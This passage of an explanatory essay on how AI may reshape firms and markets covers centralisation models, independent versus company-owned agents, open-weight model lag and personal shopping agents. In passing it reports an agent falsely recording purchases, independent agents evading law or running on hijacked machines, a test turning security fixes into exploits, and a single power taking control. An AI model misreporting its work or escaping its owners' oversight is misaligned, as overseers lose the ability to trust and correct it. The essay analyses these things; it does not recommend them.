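The headquarters always has more reason to invest when it owns the cafés, so if the condition holds, all three parties invest more and the total surplus is higher. The threshold for λ is 1.6 when α is 0.2 and 2.5 when α is 0.5. A multiplier of 2 is enough for the first manager but not for one with an autonomy of 0.5, who would average $6,500 as an owner and $6,000 otherwise. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because central ownership could still be better in her case if the extra investment by the headquarters outweighed her weaker effort.

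### Knowledge that can't move, and knowledge that can

The example so far has assumed that headquarters could run a café without its manager. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig next assume, following Hayek, that each café is useless without local knowledge that only its manager can hold.

If the headquarters owns both cafés but the other manager hasn't joined, the second café is now idle. The first manager's effort then adds $6,000 instead of $12,000, which lowers her average under central ownership from $6,000 to $5,000, below the $5,600 she would still average as an owner. A larger multiplier can't reverse this, because coordination now adds value only when all three parties are present, and then ownership makes no difference. The headquarters has the same incentive to invest either way, so local ownership is always better.

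AI can undo this result by turning local knowledge into data. Software can digitise paper records, and models can learn an expert's habits from transcripts of her work. Models can also find patterns that no manager knew about, as they do in fraud detection. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point out that a local shopkeeper once knew more than any distant executive about a customer's loyalty to peppermint ice cream, but Walmart's head office can now find such things in its sales records. Once the knowledge can move to headquarters, the threshold of 1 + 3α applies again.

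Someone still has to use all this knowledge. Suppose there are N cafés and the headquarters can coordinate only K of them. If the managers are alike, the condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α × (N + 1)/(N − 1))

With 100 cafés and an autonomy of 0.2, the threshold is about 1.2 if the headquarters can handle all of them, 2.4 if it can handle 50, and 12 if it can handle only 10. A human head office might be unable to follow more than ten cafés in detail. AI raises that number, which lowers the threshold and makes central ownership easier to justify even if the gains from coordination stay the same.

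Nobody has measured λ or α for a real chain of cafés, so the model can predict the direction of each change's effect but not its size. The model also depends on managers being people, who invest more when they expect to keep more of the proceeds. If developers had trained AI managers well, a headquarters that owned them would not have to motivate them this way, and the model's main argument for local ownership would no longer apply.

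The argument for local decisions remains. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect that AI agents, too, will meet events nobody planned for, and may need the authority to deal with them. A company can grant that authority without giving up ownership, as Andon Labs does with Luna and Mona. In many franchises, by contrast, the local operator owns the outlet but follows a manual from the head office. An economy could therefore have concentrated ownership and dispersed decisions, or the reverse.

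Brynjolfsson and Hitzig name several other exceptions. Local people may keep an advantage in rare situations because a model has few examples of them to learn from. Communication delays also favour local decisions. Signals take minutes to reach Mars, so a rover there has to act on its own, and trading firms put their algorithms next to the exchange to save fractions of a second. Law can also prevent central control, for instance by blocking a merger or requiring a licensed doctor to approve a treatment, and people may want a human judge to pass sentence.

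They expect most of these exceptions to cover a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves. They cite recent studies in which a single strong agent did better than a group. But those studies are weak evidence about who should run a thousand cafés, because a group of agents can fail through poor communication even at a task worth dividing.

### Knowledge that flows outward

The economist Avi Goldfarb replied that the same technology can weaken the centre. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, he points out that much of the knowledge in a franchise that is hard to write down is held at headquarters. Staff there know how to run an advertising campaign and manage a supply chain, whereas the manual already covers many local decisions. If AI can learn what these staff know, an independent restaurant owner could forecast demand and manage stock as well as a chain does.

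In the model, this raises α. A café manager who relied on headquarters for most things might have an autonomy of 0.2. If an AI system gave her much of the same help for a small fee, her autonomy might rise to 0.5, and the threshold for central ownership would rise from 1.6 to 2.5. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge can flow outward, but they think central ownership will still prevail where coordination matters enough. The disagreement is therefore partly quantitative, because AI raises both λ and α, and nobody knows which will rise faster relative to the threshold.

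Goldfarb also mentions a 2025 experiment in which individuals with AI performed as well as teams without it on an innovation challenge. This only partly supports his view, since a large firm can give its employees AI too. Online platforms may be better evidence. Amazon's marketplace and Shopify handle payments and logistics for millions of small sellers, who still decide what to stock and what to charge. Coordination doesn't require a common owner, although a platform that sets fees and ranks search results has a lot of power over its sellers.

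His argument depends on AI spreading widely. He expects this because personal computers and the internet spread quickly, and 40% of American adults under 65 were using generative AI by late 2024. But using a chatbot is much cheaper than running thousands of agents, so a large firm could keep its advantage by buying more compute. And if every small café gets its forecasts from the same AI company, that company may end up directing them much as a headquarters would.

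Sam Altman of OpenAI has predicted a one-person company worth a billion dollars. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig see such a company as a sign that AI could concentrate the economy further, while Goldfarb thinks it could equally represent radical decentralisation. The company would be tiny by headcount but large by sales, and its one employee might direct thousands of agents. The economy would be highly centralised if a handful of these companies supplied most of what people buy, but far more dispersed than it is today if there were a million of them, each with a small share of its market.

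### A sudden jump in scope

A firm can also widen its scope, the range of its activities, by entering unrelated businesses. Chen, Elliott and Koh (2023), in *Capability Accumulation and Conglomeratization in the Information Age*, built a model to explain why internet companies have bought so many other firms. In their model, each firm holds scarce capabilities, such as skill in handling data, that help it compete in several markets. Firms can merge to pool their capabilities, split up, or acquire capabilities that no firm yet has. An industry structure is stable when no firm could profit from any of these moves.

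In a model by Chen and colleagues, the upper and lower bounds on the size of the largest firm in a stable structure jump as more markets come to value the same capabilities. Hadfield and Koh apply the model, which Koh also worked on, to AI. Agents may carry skills from one industry to another, and they may make it cheaper to hold many capabilities inside one firm. Together these changes could suddenly replace many specialised firms with a few that operate in almost every market.

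In a simple random network, a gradual change can have a sudden effect. Suppose there are 10,000 markets, and two are linked whenever a firm in one would profit by entering the other. If the links are random and each market has half a link on average, the largest connected group contains a few dozen markets at most, so a firm that expands from link to link soon has to stop. If cheaper coordination raises the average to two links, a single group contains about 8,000 markets. The shift from small groups to one large group begins as the average passes one link. The model by Chen and colleagues is more detailed, but this example shows why steady growth in firms' scope today could be a poor guide to what happens later.

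A few very broad firms wouldn't necessarily be monopolies. Suppose there are 100 markets, each with five firms of equal size that operate nowhere else. If the 500 firms merge into five, each active in all 100 markets, customers in every market can still choose between five suppliers, and the four largest still have 80% of sales. But the economy now has five independent decision-makers instead of 500. Any two of them compete in all 100 markets, which may make them less willing to start a price war.

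Hoberg and Phillips, in *Scope, Scale, and Concentration*, find that US firms have already widened their scope over about 30 years, mainly through acquisitions and research, and that the usual measures of concentration don't capture this. Scope grew by 60% between 1989 and 2017, according to the Tuck School of Business, where Phillips teaches. Investors valued the broader firms more highly, whereas they had tended to mark down the old conglomerates. This happened before firms had AI agents, so it shows that widening scope can add value but not that AI will speed it up.

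### What has happened to firms so far

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find early signs of centralisation in retail. In the 1980s, the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, which cookies to bake and when to hand out free samples. Its co-founder said the manager's job was to carry out the plan. Walmart linked its stores to head office by satellite from 1987, and central staff then decided what each store would stock.

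Larger firms have meanwhile gained market share. Shops that belonged to no chain accounted for about half of American retail sales and employment in 1977 and about a third in 2007. The four largest retailers had less than 15% of the market in the 1970s and now have more than 40%. In the private sector as a whole, the four largest firms' share has risen by five to eight percentage points since the late 1990s. Firms that invest heavily in information technology have grown especially large, mostly in sales rather than employees.

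These figures fit the prediction but don't test it very well. Most of them describe databases and barcode scanners. They also measure how much large firms sell, which is a poor guide to who makes decisions. A national chain that lets its store managers choose the stock adds as much to concentration as Mrs. Fields did. Greater national concentration also doesn't have to mean less local competition. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite a finding that most of the rise in national retail concentration since 1990 came from chains expanding into new areas, and a new chain store can give local shoppers more choice.

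They suggest a better test would be whether firms that adopt AI then centralise their decisions. The most useful cases would be those where AI could lead to either more or less centralisation. If a restaurant chain gave its branches AI forecasting, for example, researchers could see whether head office took over the ordering or the branches started to order for themselves.

### Planning a whole economy

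An economy of larger firms is still far from one run by a single planner. Goldfarb doubts that a model of one organisation supports sweeping conclusions about Hayek and socialism. Planning an entire economy faces several further objections, even with very capable AI.

The size of the computation is probably the weakest of these objections to central planning. In the 1960s, Lange called the market a pre-electronic computing device and thought a computer could solve its equations in under a second. A standard method of solving n equations with n unknowns takes very roughly n³ steps. For ten million products, that is 10²¹ steps, or about 17 minutes on a machine that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second. If the planner treats each product as a different good in each of 100 cities, the same method takes about 32 years. But a planner can cut the work enormously because most products use only a few others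 as inputs. Getting the right numbers to put into the equations is harder than solving them.

People may have reasons to give planners wrong figures. Suppose a factory can make 100 machines a month, and its manager gets a bonus for meeting a target that the planner bases on her own report. She gains by reporting 80. In a market, a buyer who exaggerates her need for steel has to pay for the extra steel. AI could check the factory manager's report against cameras and electricity use, but HumanProgress, a site that favours free markets, warns that planners' data become unreliable as people change their behaviour to avoid being monitored.

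The problem should be smaller among AI managers that all belong to the planner, since they have no income to protect. They can still send false reports by mistake, as Vendo did when it recorded purchases of supplies it had never bought. People's wishes are harder to check than a factory's output, because no camera can record what someone would give up for a shorter journey to work. Acemoglu (2023) notes that a planner would have to know each person's preferences among millions of products and their ideas about where to use their talents.

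Some knowledge doesn't exist until someone acts. Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* uses the Sony Walkman as an example. Sony's market research consistently suggested that nobody wanted a tape player that couldn't record, but its co-founder Akio Morita launched one in 1979 anyway. People discovered they wanted a Walkman partly because it existed, so no survey, however large, could have shown the demand beforehand.

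The example is less hostile to central direction than it looks, because Morita used his authority at the top of a large company to overrule everyone else. A central planner can also experiment. A chain with a thousand cafés can try a new menu in ten of them. What a single planner lacks is a second opinion. Suppose that any one investor has a 10% chance of backing an idea that sounds foolish but is good. With one investor, the idea has a 10% chance of being tried. With ten who judge independently, it has a 65% chance:

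1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

Dispersed ownership loses much of this advantage if all ten firms consult copies of the same AI model, because the copies' errors may be correlated. A planner could try to recover some of it by running several different models, each with its own budget, but would have to resist cancelling the projects it disliked.

The Cosmos Institute also argues that a banker who senses trouble in a conversation with a borrower draws on years of local experience that no dataset contains. This objection is riskier because it depends on what AI can't yet do. The philosopher Michael Polanyi similarly thought that no amount of theory could replace a driver's skill, and the institute concedes that self-driving cars now perform well. Those cars learned from examples of driving rather than from theory, and a model could learn the same way from many thousands of loan interviews.

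Even if all these objections to complete planning succeed, an economy could still be far more centralised than today's. A commenter on the Cosmos Institute essay compared a human body with an ant colony. The body is much more centralised than the colony, but it isn't centrally planned in every detail, because individual cells do most of the work. AI might similarly make the economy more centralised while leaving many decisions to local agents.

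The economy may also become harder to plan as planners improve. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig call this a "red queen" scenario, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place. AI agents would create new products, contracts and strategies that a planner would have to take into account. In the model with many cafés, a headquarters that can handle 50 out of 100 cafés needs a coordination multiplier of about 2.4. If AI doubles its capacity to 100 but the number of cafés also doubles to 200, it still needs a multiplier of about 2.4.

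Some of this complexity comes from rivalry, and a planner could remove it by merging the rivals. A single owner of IBM's five simulated sellers, for example, could have ended their price wars by setting and keeping the monopoly price. Firms facing rivals with equally good AI may therefore find merging more attractive, if the law allows it. But the merged firm would still face customers whose agents could search for substitutes whenever it raised a price.

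## Whether independent agents could compete with owned ones

Independent agents could compete even in an economy of very large firms if independence made them better at their work. An independent agent has to buy its own compute and find its own customers, while an owned agent can often rely on its owner for both. Which one wins a customer depends partly on whether autonomy has commercial value and partly on what each pays for its inputs.

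### Whether autonomy pays

In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that people could get most of the benefit of advanced AI from tools that only give advice. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and displays the best one, and a person drives. The essayist Gwern replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents that act on their own conclusions would outcompete such tools. People who ask for directions want to reach their destination and would rather not drive.

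Gwern's economic argument is that human supervision causes delay. If a trading program takes one second to decide and a supervisor takes another second to approve the decision, even an infinitely fast program can only halve the total time. The supervisor becomes more of a handicap as the program improves. Something similar happened in chess contests where people teamed up with programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, Gwern writes, teams were increasingly winning because the human on the other side had made a mistake, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square.

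Gwern also expects agents to be more intelligent than tools. An agent can do anything a tool can, since it can choose to only give advice. It can also choose which data to learn from and how long to think about a problem, so it learns more efficiently. This assumes that the agent has enough experience to discover when acting doesn't help.

Drexler, who had proposed software markets with Miller in 1988, took a very different view in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that customers value AI systems for the services they provide. Sotala (2020) records a definition of a service as a system that produces a bounded result with bounded resources in a bounded time. Translating a document is a service by this definition, however much the translator has to know about the world. Drexler's services can include agents if their tasks are stable and limited. He saw "no compelling value" in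 a general agent that rewrites itself and pursues open-ended goals, because a firm could do the same work by combining specialised systems. The firm could also test each system separately and have some of them check the others.

Drexler's distinction between tactics and strategy also limits the argument about delay. Speed matters in tactical decisions, such as when to sell a share, and he accepted that firms would hand these to machines. A strategy takes months or years to carry out, so a manager who spends an hour choosing among several good plans loses very little.

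The agents on sale in 2025 and 2026 give each view some support. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says coding and agent tasks took Anthropic's annual revenue rate above $65 billion, so customers clearly want software that does the work. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online companion to a book about the dangers of AI, observes that developers make their systems more agentic because users want it. But a programmer typically gives a coding agent a task with a definite end, which is close to Drexler's idea of a service. Luna, which had the far more open-ended task of running a shop, lost money.

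Drexler's remark about value has held up less well. Many people would like an agent whose only instruction is to make money, and some OpenClaw users have tried to build one. Drexler did expect people to try this, and he named "money-maximizers" as a particularly difficult problem.

Neither argument shows that independent agents would have an advantage over owned ones. If quick decisions are profitable, an owner can stop approving each one and still keep the profit, as trading firms do.

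### The same job at two costs

Suppose two agents do the same job equally well, and each charges $40. The compute for the job costs $20 to provide. One agent belongs to a company with its own data centre, so the company pays $20 and keeps $20. The other agent is independent and rents the same compute at a 50% mark-up, so it pays $30 and keeps $10.

| Price of the job | Owned agent's profit | Independent agent's profit |
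|---|---|---|
| $40 | $20 | $10 |
| $35 | $15 | $5 |
| $30 | $10 | $0 |
| $25 | $5 | −$5 |

If the price falls below $30, the independent agent has to leave the market, while the owned agent can stay until the price reaches $20. If compute costs c and the mark-up is m, the independent agent's lowest workable price is (1 + m) × c.

The table exaggerates the owner's advantage if the company could rent out all its compute at $30. Each job its own agent does would then cost it $30 in lost rent, so it would have no reason to accept a job at $28. The owner's cost really is lower if some of the machines would otherwise stand idle, if billing and fraud make outside customers expensive to serve, or if the company is so large that renting out more compute would push the price down. Many owned agents have no such advantage. Andon Labs, for example, buys Luna's model calls from Anthropic, much as an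 independent agent would have to.

An independent agent could buy compute more easily than experience. Drexler points out that a thousand agents that pool what they learn gain experience a thousand times as fast as one. Suppose an unusual problem comes up once in 10,000 jobs. An independent agent that does ten jobs a day will meet it about once every three years, and may handle it badly each time. A company with a thousand such agents will meet it about once a day, and can update them all once it has found a fix. Asking a human expert about every new situation could bankrupt a single agent, but costs very little per agent when a large fleet shares the answers. Independent agents could pool their experience too, though they would be helping their competitors.

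Customers may also pay less for work from an agent they can't sue. Suppose one job in twenty goes wrong and does $100 of damage, which a customer could recover from a company but not from an agent with an anonymous wallet. Hiring the independent agent then adds an expected cost of $5, so it has to charge $35 to compete with an owned agent at $40. It could instead lock $100 in a smart contract that pays the customer if the job fails. But someone both sides trust would have to decide whether the job had failed, and the agent would need $100 to spare, which is twice what Agent A, the imaginary freelance programmer, started with.

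An independent agent would have difficulty borrowing money because a lender would have little to seize. A good reputation would help with customers and lenders, but it takes time to earn. An agent that can reappear under a new name also has less to lose by cheating. A company can put its established name on a new agent from the first day.

*The Agentic Clusterfuck*, a forum post, imagines huge numbers of self-funding agents built on open-weight models, and gives about a 35% chance that something like this happens within a few years. A commenter on the post doubts that independent agents would survive, because companies get cheaper compute, storage and electricity and already have business contacts. Any of these companies could therefore start a new agent for less than an independent one needs to keep running. This argument is plausible for ordinary work, but it omits the disadvantages of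 having an owner.

### What an owner costs

An owner may pay people to review an agent's work, insure it and make sure it follows the law. If this adds $6 to each job in the example, the owned agent's lowest workable price rises from $20 to $26. The independent agent still can't compete once owned agents charge less than $35, because it needs $30 for compute and customers want a $5 discount. In general, an independent agent can undercut an owned one only if

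s > m × c + d

where s is what having an owner adds to the cost of a job, and d is the discount that customers demand from an independent agent. Here the right side is 0.5 × $20 + $5 = $15, so independence is an advantage only if an owner adds more than $15 a job.

Slow approval can put an owned agent at a disadvantage. If a company insists on checking each of its agent's quotes, an independent agent that replies at once will win the impatient customers. But the company can end that advantage by dropping the check.

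Small markets better protect independent agents from competition with company-owned ones. Suppose a company's lawyers and managers spend $2,000 deciding whether to enter a new line of work, and the whole market is 100 jobs. At $14 profit a job, the company would make $1,400, which is $600 less than it spent on the decision. An independent agent that charges $35 a job and pays $30 for compute could make $500 from the same market. This protection lasts only while the company's decisions stay expensive. If the company lets its agents enter small markets without asking, it avoids the $2,000 cost.

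Rules may raise an owner's costs the most, because a company with assets and a known address has to obey them. An agent that nobody can find may be able to ignore licensing, tax and safety law, at least for a while. Some of the work that lawful owners avoid is criminal. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 test in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, before users had received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. Epoch ran the test as research, but it shows that some valuable and dangerous work requires only a downloadable model and a fairly small budget.

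The sceptical commenter on *The Agentic Clusterfuck* thinks that even lawbreaking won't make independent agents competitive, because criminal cartels and intelligence agencies would own cheaper ones. Another commenter worries that fraud will remain profitable because legitimate businesses won't compete for it. Both could be right, and agents would then commit a lot of crime, but mostly on someone's behalf. An agent that ran on hijacked computers would avoid the cost disadvantage, since it would pay nothing for compute. But it would no longer be a paying customer, and it would become a target for everyone whose machines it used.

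### Four months behind

An independent agent can use the newest closed models only while their developers agree to sell to it. Otherwise it must use open-weight models. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on Epoch's index of overall capability, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025 Epoch AI had estimated the gap at three months and 7 points, so open-weight models weren't obviously catching up.

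How far open-weight models lag depends on the task. Epoch found that they were six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities and about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

The measured lag also depends on what one counts. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index and found that the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. Both scored about 51, but the best closed model had by then reached 60. This kind of lag is the time since a closed model first reached the same level, so it can stay short just after the best closed models have improved sharply. Companies may also have better models in-house than any they sell. Epoch's data include AI Co-Mathematician, a system that Google DeepMind had announced but not released.

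An independent agent that always switches to the newest open-weight model could stay about four months behind for years. How much this lag hurts it depends on how long each opportunity stays profitable. If a new closed model makes some job profitable for a year, independent agents can compete for the last eight months, but if competition removes the profit within three months, they arrive too late to earn any. Even when the profit lasts a year, owned agents will probably have driven the price down by the time independent ones arrive.

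The lag can also work like a mark-up on compute. Suppose better models halve the compute needed for a job every year. An agent that is four months behind then needs about 26% more compute than one with the newest model, since 2^(4/12) ≈ 1.26. In the earlier example, where the independent agent also pays a 50% mark-up, its compute bill becomes

$20 × 1.5 × 1.26 = $37.80

At a price of $40, the independent agent keeps only $2.20, even before giving customers a discount. If it were seven months behind, its bill would be about $45 and it would lose money.

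However, a customer who needs a simple program that works won't pay extra for a model better than the job requires. Cloutier and colleagues say that nobody used DeepSeek's R1, the open-weight model that caused a stir in January 2025, for economically valuable work, but that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that customers buy from Anthropic. Independent agents should therefore do best at routine work that open-weight models already handle well, and worst in direct contests such as trading or computer security, where a slightly weaker agent can lose most of the time.

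All this depends on someone continuing to publish good models. Training one is expensive, and a company that now gives its models away may start charging for them. If all open-weight releases stopped while closed models kept improving at the same pace, a four-month lag would grow to sixteen months after a year.

### The power of suppliers

Qu and colleagues note that no company can disable a cryptographic wallet. An independent agent may therefore have less trouble protecting its savings than finding a company that will accept them as payment.

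If only one company rents out suitable compute, it can raise the price of a job's compute from $30 to just under $35, the most the independent agent can charge for the job. The agent will probably pay, since a few cents of profit is better than closing. It is then independent only in a narrow sense, because the supplier collects nearly the whole surplus, as an owner would, without being responsible for what the agent does.

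Competition between suppliers limits this power. If two companies offer the same compute, neither can charge much more than the other unless moving is costly. An agent that would lose $200 of work by moving, and expects to do 100 more jobs, will pay up to $2 more per job to stay.

A compute supplier that runs its own agents has to choose between serving rival agents and replacing them. At the original prices, it earns a $10 mark-up whenever an independent agent does a job. If its own agent did the job, it would earn $40 − $20 − $6 = $14. It therefore gains by refusing to serve independent agents if it expects to win the jobs itself. If reviews, insurance and legal compliance cost it more than $10 a job, it would earn more by selling compute to independent agents and letting them take the risk. Companies do supply their competitors. For example, Amazon rents servers to Netflix, although it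 has its own video service.

Refusal works only if nearly all suppliers refuse. Suppose there are 20 hosting companies, and each has a 90% chance of turning an independent agent away. If they decide separately, the agent has an 88% chance of finding at least one that accepts it:

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

The chance would be much lower if the companies shared a blacklist or had to follow the same law on checking identity. Developers of closed models are in a stronger position because there are fewer of them, but nobody can take back an open-weight model that an agent has already downloaded.

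An agent that every large supplier refused to serve might still run on an ordinary computer. Epoch reported in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier AI a year or less after it appears. But someone would have to own the computer and pay for the electricity, and that person could switch the agent off.

### How the competition might end

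Independent agents could survive at the edges of the economy even if a large company were able to drive them out. If a market had 100 jobs and each cost the company $26, it could win them all by charging just under $35, for a profit of about $900. At its current price of $40, it would make $14 on each job it kept, so it would earn more by leaving the price alone until independent agents had taken 36 jobs. It would then earn 64 × $14 = $896, and a price cut would become worthwhile.

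In this way, small rivals can survive for years under a large firm's high prices. Agents that copy themselves might reach the limit in weeks and trigger the price cut that ruins them. A tolerant competitor is therefore not enough to sustain a fringe of independent agents. Several suppliers would also have to sell to anyone who pays, companies would have to keep releasing good open-weight models, and there would have to be enough work that owners find too small or too troublesome. Strict rules that bind owners but that independent agents can easily escape would enlarge the fringe, since they raise s without changing the other side of the inequality.

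An economy dominated by a few owners seems more likely on present evidence. This would happen if cheap compute, pooled experience and customers' trust were worth more than the cost of supervision in most markets. It would also require more than one source of chips, electricity and strong models, so that no dominant owner could cut off the others. Independent agents might still exist, much as street traders do alongside supermarkets, but they would have little effect on prices.

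The most extreme outcome is a singleton, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in *What is a Singleton?* (2006) as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can both prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the most important features of its domain. A singleton could be an AI system, but Bostrom's definition also covers a democratic world government or a set of global norms that enforce themselves. An economy with three dominant owners is not a singleton, because each has to take account of the other two and of governments.

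To get that far, one company or system would have to extend its lead faster than rivals could catch up or join forces. If the work that AI can do with a given amount of compute doubles every year, a developer four months ahead has an advantage of only about 26%, which two rivals could more than match by combining. If AI systems sped up AI research until the doubling took a month, a four-month lead would be a sixteenfold advantage. The leader would also have to keep its methods secret, secure enough chips and electricity, and either win over the world's governments or overpower them.

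Drexler argues that if many parties already have very capable AI systems for analysis and security, a single new agent can't easily become far more powerful than everyone else. He also argues that a large collection of AI services need not behave like one agent with one goal. But one person or company could own and direct the whole collection, and would then be a singleton even if none of the services had goals of its own.

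A singleton wouldn't have to plan the whole economy. It could leave prices and products to markets for the reasons Hayek gave, and step in only when something threatened its control. Independent agents could then go on trading, but only while the singleton allowed it.

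## Markets in which personal agents trade for people

The agents compared so far sell things for a company or for themselves, but customers could have agents too. If every person and every firm had one, the agents could search, bargain and buy from each other, while people mostly said what they wanted and paid for it. Someone planning a wedding for 80 guests might give her agent the date, the budget and the guests' allergies. The agent would ask the agents of 200 caterers for a menu and a price, answer their questions, and come back with three offers. If she phoned caterers herself, she would probably contact only a few.

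Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues argue in *The Coasean Singularity?* (2025) that agents like hers could greatly lower transaction costs, which Coase used to explain why firms exist.

### What cheaper dealing would change

People may use an agent because it decides better than they would, or because it saves enough effort to justify a slightly worse decision. A household that could save $60 a year by changing insurers may sensibly stay with its current one if comparing policies takes three hours and it values its time at $25 an hour. If an agent does the work for $2, the household should switch. Insurers that charge loyal customers more would then have to cut their renewal prices or lose those customers. Shahidi and colleagues give phone contracts as another example, because firms profit when customers misjudge how much they will use their phones.

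Agents may help most where one side trades far more often than the other. A family might buy a home once in ten years from someone who has sold hundreds, but its agent could draw on millions of earlier sales. A home seller is easier to represent than a buyer, though. The seller mainly wants a high price and a quick sale, while the buyer may care about dozens of things, some of which she couldn't list. Shahidi and colleagues therefore expect agents to spread more slowly where preferences are complicated.

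Agents could also make some better market rules practical. In 1962 the mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley described a procedure called deferred acceptance. Each worker applies to her favourite employer. Each employer provisionally keeps the best applicants it has room for and rejects the rest, who then apply to their next choice, and this continues until there are no more rejections. The result is stable, meaning that no worker and employer would both prefer each other to the match they got. A worker also can't gain by lying about her preferences. But she has to rank the jobs, and ranking 1,000 of them can take about 8,500 comparisons between pairs, or almost 24 hours at ten seconds each. An agent that knew her tastes could rank them for her.

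Prices are less certain to fall. Many economists expected the internet to remove most price differences between shops, because customers could compare prices easily. This mostly did not happen, partly because sellers made their prices harder to compare. A hotel can advertise a room at $90 and add a $35 cleaning fee. An agent will add the two together, but the hotel could respond by asking ten questions about the guest before quoting a price, and charging more if the answers suggest that she would pay it. Her agent might then get a lower price by refusing to answer.

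### When messages cost nothing

When messages take little effort to send, everyone can end up worse off, even if each sender gains by sending more. Suppose 100 people are applying for 100 jobs. An application takes an hour to write, so each person sends five, and each employer receives five on average. Once agents write the applications, everyone applies for all 100 jobs. An employer who spends ten minutes on each application now needs nearly 17 hours instead of 50 minutes, and there are still only 100 jobs. An applicant who kept sending five would only hurt her own chances.

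The applications also become less informative. When people could send only five, applying showed that someone seriously wanted the job. Employers could have their own agents read the applications, which would save time but wouldn't reveal who was keen.

A small charge could restore some of that information. At $3 each, five applications would cost $15 and a hundred would cost $300, so most people would choose carefully. Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to add such fees or limits, and note that the internet company Cloudflare already lets website owners charge automated visitors. But a fee is harder on poor applicants. Limiting everyone to ten free applications would avoid this problem, as long as nobody could open a second account.

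### Open networks and closed platforms

In an open network, any personal agent could contact any firm's agent, much as any browser can open any website. On a closed platform, often called a walled garden, one company decides which agents may take part and which sellers they can reach.

Whether agents trade through a platform or an open network affects who receives the savings. Suppose a booking platform takes 15% of a $200 hotel bill, or $30. In an open network, the guest's agent could deal directly with the hotel, and guest and hotel could share the $30. But the platform also checks that the hotel exists and may refund the guest if something goes wrong. If that protection is worth $12 to her, dealing directly leaves $18 to share. An open network would need its own ways to find honest sellers and settle disputes, and many companies would have to agree on common technical standards.

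Shahidi and colleagues make a related distinction between agents that customers bring with them and "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends to its visitors. A borrowed agent is easy to set up and can use the platform's private data, but it may steer customers towards whatever earns the platform most. A customer's own agent can compare several platforms if they allow it access. Some platforms already use lawsuits, terms of service and technical rules to keep outside agents away, and they reasonably object that these agents use data the platforms pay to maintain. Andrey Fradkin, a co-author, works for Amazon, but the chapter doesn't represent the company's views.

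Bringing your own agent doesn't remove the conflict of interest if its developer earns money from advertising or commissions. If the agent is free to use and a hotel pays its developer $20 for each booking, it has much the same conflict as the platform's agent.

A platform also affects what customers learn from one another. According to the model in *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* (2026), the effect of better search on later customers depends partly on what the platform observes and shares. If a hundred agents ask a hotel about noise at night and don't share the answers, the next agent has to ask again, and the hotel's reviews will come only from people who chose to stay there.

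### Four versions of one market

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in December 2025 in which personal agents traded real goods for 69 of the company's employees in San Francisco. Claude first interviewed each employee, usually for less than ten minutes, about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. Each agent then had $100 to spend. The agents posted offers and haggled on the office messaging system, and their owners couldn't intervene or approve deals.

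Anthropic ran four versions of the market at the same time. In runs A and D, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In runs B and C, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Only run A was real, and participants learned this only after answering a survey about all four.

The agents in run A made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. People then met to exchange the goods, and one received a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

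In the mixed runs, people with Opus, the better model, completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. Across all four runs, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The average price was about $20. With these differences, someone who bought five things and sold five would have been about $26 worse off with Haiku. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. These price differences mostly move money from one person to another, while the extra deals can make both sides better off.

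The participants didn't seem to notice. They scored each deal from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair and 1 or 7 meant that one side had lost out. Deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and those made by Haiku 4.06. These averages are weak evidence, because deals that were unfair in opposite directions would cancel out. The rankings are better evidence. Among the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 preferred the Haiku result. 28 coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. But 17 out of 28 is also about what we would expect if 60% of people preferred the Opus result, so a larger survey might have found that people do notice.

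Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on its results, so the owner of a weaker agent may be unable to compensate with better instructions. But the participants were colleagues who had volunteered, and the market wasn't especially competitive. Professional sellers would have more reason to exploit a weak agent.

### Whether better agents widen inequality

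Good human negotiators are scarce and expensive, but developers can copy a good agent. Shahidi and colleagues expect copying to limit what suppliers can charge for an agent, which might give ordinary customers better representation than they have today. Having the best agent would matter less if shops kept fixed prices, since there would be nothing to negotiate.

The advantage could last if an agent does better with more compute. Suppose an extra $200 a year of compute saves a household 1% of what it spends. A household that spends $40,000 a year would save $400, more than the compute costs, while one that spends $10,000 would save only $100. Better agents would then go mainly to people with more money.

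Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) add in *Virtual Agent Economies* that agents might negotiate almost continuously, much like the programs that now trade shares. A small advantage on each deal could then add up to a large one over a year. This would be less of a concern if the gains from extra compute ran out soon. Shahidi and colleagues expect them to run out eventually.

### A market of simulated restaurants

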